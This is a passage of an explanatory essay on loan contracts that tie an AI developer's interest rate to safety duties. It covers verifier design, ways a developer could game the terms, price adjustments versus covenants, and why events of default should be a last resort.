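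However, those clauses do not treat an inaccurate certificate as a breach, so a developer that hid a missed duty would owe no more than one that admitted it. If the verifier finds half of all hidden misses, hiding one costs $30 million on average, while admitting it costs $60 million. To make admitting a miss cheaper than hiding it, the contract would have to more than double the charge when the developer deliberately concealed the miss. The lenders' lawyers would need to justify the amount, because English courts can refuse to enforce a charge that is out of all proportion to the lender's legitimate interest.

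### Can the developer game it?

The developer could **narrow a definition** by rewriting its safety framework so that the tests apply only to "major" models. To prevent this, the contract puts the five duties and the meanings of "serious" and "critical" in a schedule that the developer cannot change without the lenders' consent. The Chancery Lane Project, which publishes model climate clauses, has similar wording for a borrower's sustainability strategy. The borrower needs written consent to change the strategy, and a majority of lenders decides whether to give it but cannot unreasonably refuse. In the safety contract, consent should cover only the schedule, because lenders with a veto over the whole framework could block a stricter one.

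A majority vote is also more practical than a unanimous one. When Anthropic was expanding its credit line in August 2026, it asked the most active banks for about $1.25 billion each and less active ones for about $750 million or less, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's pre-IPO credit facility set to exceed $10 billion, Bloomberg News reports*. At those amounts, a $15 billion loan would need at least 12 banks and perhaps more than 20. Under a unanimous rule, any one bank could block a sensible change.

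Renegotiation creates another loophole. Pinsent Masons explain that, under the August 2026 model clauses, a merger or change of method can reopen a KPI if the change would materially affect that KPI. If the parties then cannot agree on an amendment, the lenders can vote to remove the sustainability label. Environmental Finance's *The LMA's draft Sustainability-Linked Loan provisions, explained* reports that some LMA members had wanted the margin to rise when this happens, but the LMA chose to switch off the price adjustment. A developer that expected to pay $15 million more could therefore benefit from a failed negotiation. The safety contract should keep the old definitions in force until the parties agree on new ones, and any increase already due should remain payable.

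**Looking less hard** for incidents would leave the developer with fewer to disclose, so the planted incidents test for this. If detections are independent, a developer that catches 90 percent of incidents passes the test 98 percent of the time, while one that catches 60 percent passes less than 1 percent of the time. With only ten planted incidents and a pass mark of eight, the developer that catches 60 percent would pass 17 percent of the time.

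Staff may know about problems that never set off an alert, so the contract lets employees and contractors report directly to the verifier and stops the developer from using confidentiality agreements against them. Retaliation counts as a missed critical duty. Employees don't sign the loan contract, so they might not be able to enforce these promises unless it gives them that right. The 2023 model clauses give enforceable rights to another outsider, the sustainability coordinator, which is a bank that helps the borrower choose KPIs before signing.

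The developer could also move a risky model to a subsidiary or keep it for internal use. The contract should cover every model that any company in the group trains or runs, whether or not the public can use it. Slaughter and May note that lenders can already set KPIs for a whole group. A joint venture 49 percent owned by the developer might still fall outside the definition of the group, so the contract should also cover any model that another company trains with the developer's staff, chips or weights. Setting a minimum amount of training compute would exclude small experiments.

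**Timing** is harder to exploit because the contract counts every day of the year. A developer that delays a risky release until January 1 only moves it into the next year's results. The verifier cannot be there every day, so it inspects on random, unannounced dates. If the developer switches off its monitoring for 30 days of the year, there is about a 29 percent chance that at least one of four inspections falls in that period, and about a 64 percent chance with 12 inspections. Requiring the developer to keep logs improves these odds, because an inspector who finds a gap in them can ask what happened.

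The last year of the loan needs its own clause because the verifier will report on that year after the developer has repaid the loan, when no interest is left to adjust. The developer should therefore set aside up to $45 million before the loan ends and settle the last adjustment from that money. The same rule should apply if the developer repays early.

Finally, the developer could **influence the verifier**. In most sustainability-linked loans, lenders let the borrower choose any verifier that meets certain conditions on independence and experience. Here, the lenders appoint the verifier and fix its fee in advance. An existing model clause that requires the borrower to tell the lenders if a verifier threatens to resign is also useful. The verifier should address its report to the lenders as well, so that they can hold it responsible for careless work. This is not normal practice, and the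 verifier would probably charge more for it.

Lenders would still profit when the developer missed a target, which might lead them to choose a harsh verifier. The contract could instead send any extra interest to a fund for independent safety testing. Slaughter and May describe similar "pay-away" clauses, which send the money to a charity or a sustainable project. They say few loans use them, perhaps because agreeing on who should get the money is hard. A safety fund would remove the lenders' reason to be too harsh, but it would give them less reason to act when the developer missed a target.

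### What the clauses leave open

The biggest weakness is that a developer could meet all three targets and still release a dangerous model. Suppose it completes every test, gives the evaluators their full time, and learns from them that the model could help someone build a biological weapon. If it releases the model anyway, it may still have met all five duties and could earn the $45 million discount.

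A sixth duty could forbid the release of any model that the evaluators consider too dangerous. This would give the evaluators a veto over the developer's most important decisions, and few developers would accept that in return for a cheaper loan. A weaker version would require the board to publish its reasons for overruling the evaluators. That would discourage some reckless releases but would not stop a company determined to release a model.

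The frozen definitions will also make outdated tests harder to replace, even if an independent reviewer can approve new ones. The contract depends on the verifier's skill, because a frozen definition and a random inspection date will not help much if the verifier cannot tell a thorough safety test from a superficial one.

### When a price adjustment is the wrong tool

A price adjustment works best for tasks that even a careful developer sometimes completes late or badly. It's a poor way to prevent something the developer should never do, because the developer might decide that doing it is worth paying $60 million.

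| Situation | Suitable tool |
|---|---|
| The developer fixes an audit finding late | Price adjustment |
| A regulator opens an investigation | Duty to inform the lenders |
| The developer refuses to show the verifier its logs | Covenant, with no new borrowing until it complies |
| The developer wants more money but its last security audit is two years old | Condition for drawing funds |
| The developer falsifies test records | Event of default |

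Lenders could start with a **duty to inform**. Goulston & Storrs's *Lenders Beware* (National Law Review, 2026) suggests that lenders to AI companies consider asking for reports on regulatory inquiries, material model failures, significant data incidents and AI-related lawsuits. This reporting puts little burden on the developer and would be useful even in a loan with no safety KPI.

The same article suggests that borrowers might confirm that they know of no misuse of their models. This could be reasonable for an ordinary company that uses AI, but a frontier developer with millions of users regularly catches people misusing its models, so it could hardly sign such a statement truthfully. It could instead confirm that it has told the verifier about all serious misuse it knows of.

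**Covenants** suit duties that the developer can meet at all times, such as maintaining a safety team, giving the verifier access and not punishing staff who report problems. *Lenders Beware* recommends that lenders consider covenants on AI governance, internal controls and risk management, partly because a breach can warn them of trouble before it affects repayment. According to the article, such clauses are unlikely to become standard soon.

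*The Lucrative AI Debt Market* (2025), an article in a banking law journal, argues that ordinary financial covenants should take account of AI companies' volatile revenue. Suppose a developer has quarterly revenue of $17 billion, and its loan requires at least $15 billion. If pausing a release for safety reasons cuts that revenue by 15 percent, to $14.45 billion, the developer breaks the covenant. To avoid penalizing caution, the contract could suspend this test for two quarters if the verifier confirms the reason for the pause.

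A **condition for drawing funds** is stronger, because the developer gets no money until it meets the condition. Slaughter and May mention the verifier's terms of appointment as one possible condition. In the example, this tool would be useless once the developer had drawn the full $15 billion. It would work better in a deal like the June 2026 chip financing, where lenders release the money in stages. But if they withhold one stage, the SPV may be unable to pay for chips it has already ordered. Attaching the condition to an optional expansion of the loan would be safer.

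### Why default should be a last resort

An event of default is the safety term most likely to harm the lenders themselves, though it looks like the most powerful one available because it lets them demand full repayment.

Suppose the developer has $20 billion in cash and owes $15 billion to its banks and $30 billion to other lenders. Many debt contracts have a cross-default clause, which puts a borrower in default on one debt if it defaults on another. If the banks declare a default over a missed safety test, the other lenders could demand repayment too, and $45 billion would fall due at once. Split in proportion to the debts, the cash would cover 44 percent of each. The banks would get $6.7 billion and have to wait for the rest, even though the developer had been making its payments on time.

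The banks would therefore probably overlook the breach, and the developer would know this before it decided whether to skip the test.

The threat could also discourage disclosure. A manager may be willing to report a missed duty if the cost is $60 million, but if reporting it could bankrupt the company, the manager has a strong reason to keep quiet or to interpret the duty as met. Staff would also be under more pressure to stay silent.

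A default could make the public less safe. A developer that suddenly needs cash might rush to release its next model. If its model weights were collateral for the loan, the lenders could try to sell them to a buyer with weaker safeguards. *The Lucrative AI Debt Market* warns that the nature of AI assets could complicate this kind of enforcement.

Pinsent Masons say that keeping sustainability breaches out of the events of default, as the August 2026 model clauses do, greatly reduces the risk of accidentally triggering a cross-default. Under the 2023 clauses, the only sustainability breach that counted as an event of default was continuing to call the loan sustainability-linked after lenders had removed the label, so a borrower could miss every target without triggering one.

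A safety breach could still cause a default if it breaks the borrower's general promise to obey the law. *Lenders Beware* advises lenders to consider whether this promise adequately covers AI regulation, but Slaughter and May advise borrowers to exclude from it anything that already counts as a sustainability breach. For a law like SB 53, which requires developers to follow their own frameworks, the best compromise is probably to exclude honest mistakes but not deliberate deception.

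The contract should reserve default for falsified records, deliberate concealment of a serious incident and continued refusal to give the verifier access. A developer that refuses access should first get written notice and time to comply. The Asia-Pacific loan association's model clauses for green loans, as Norton Rose Fulbright describe them, give the parties 45 days to bring a loan back into compliance before it can lose its label. The safety contract could use the same period, suspend new borrowing during it, and require two-thirds of the lenders to agree before anyone could demand repayment.
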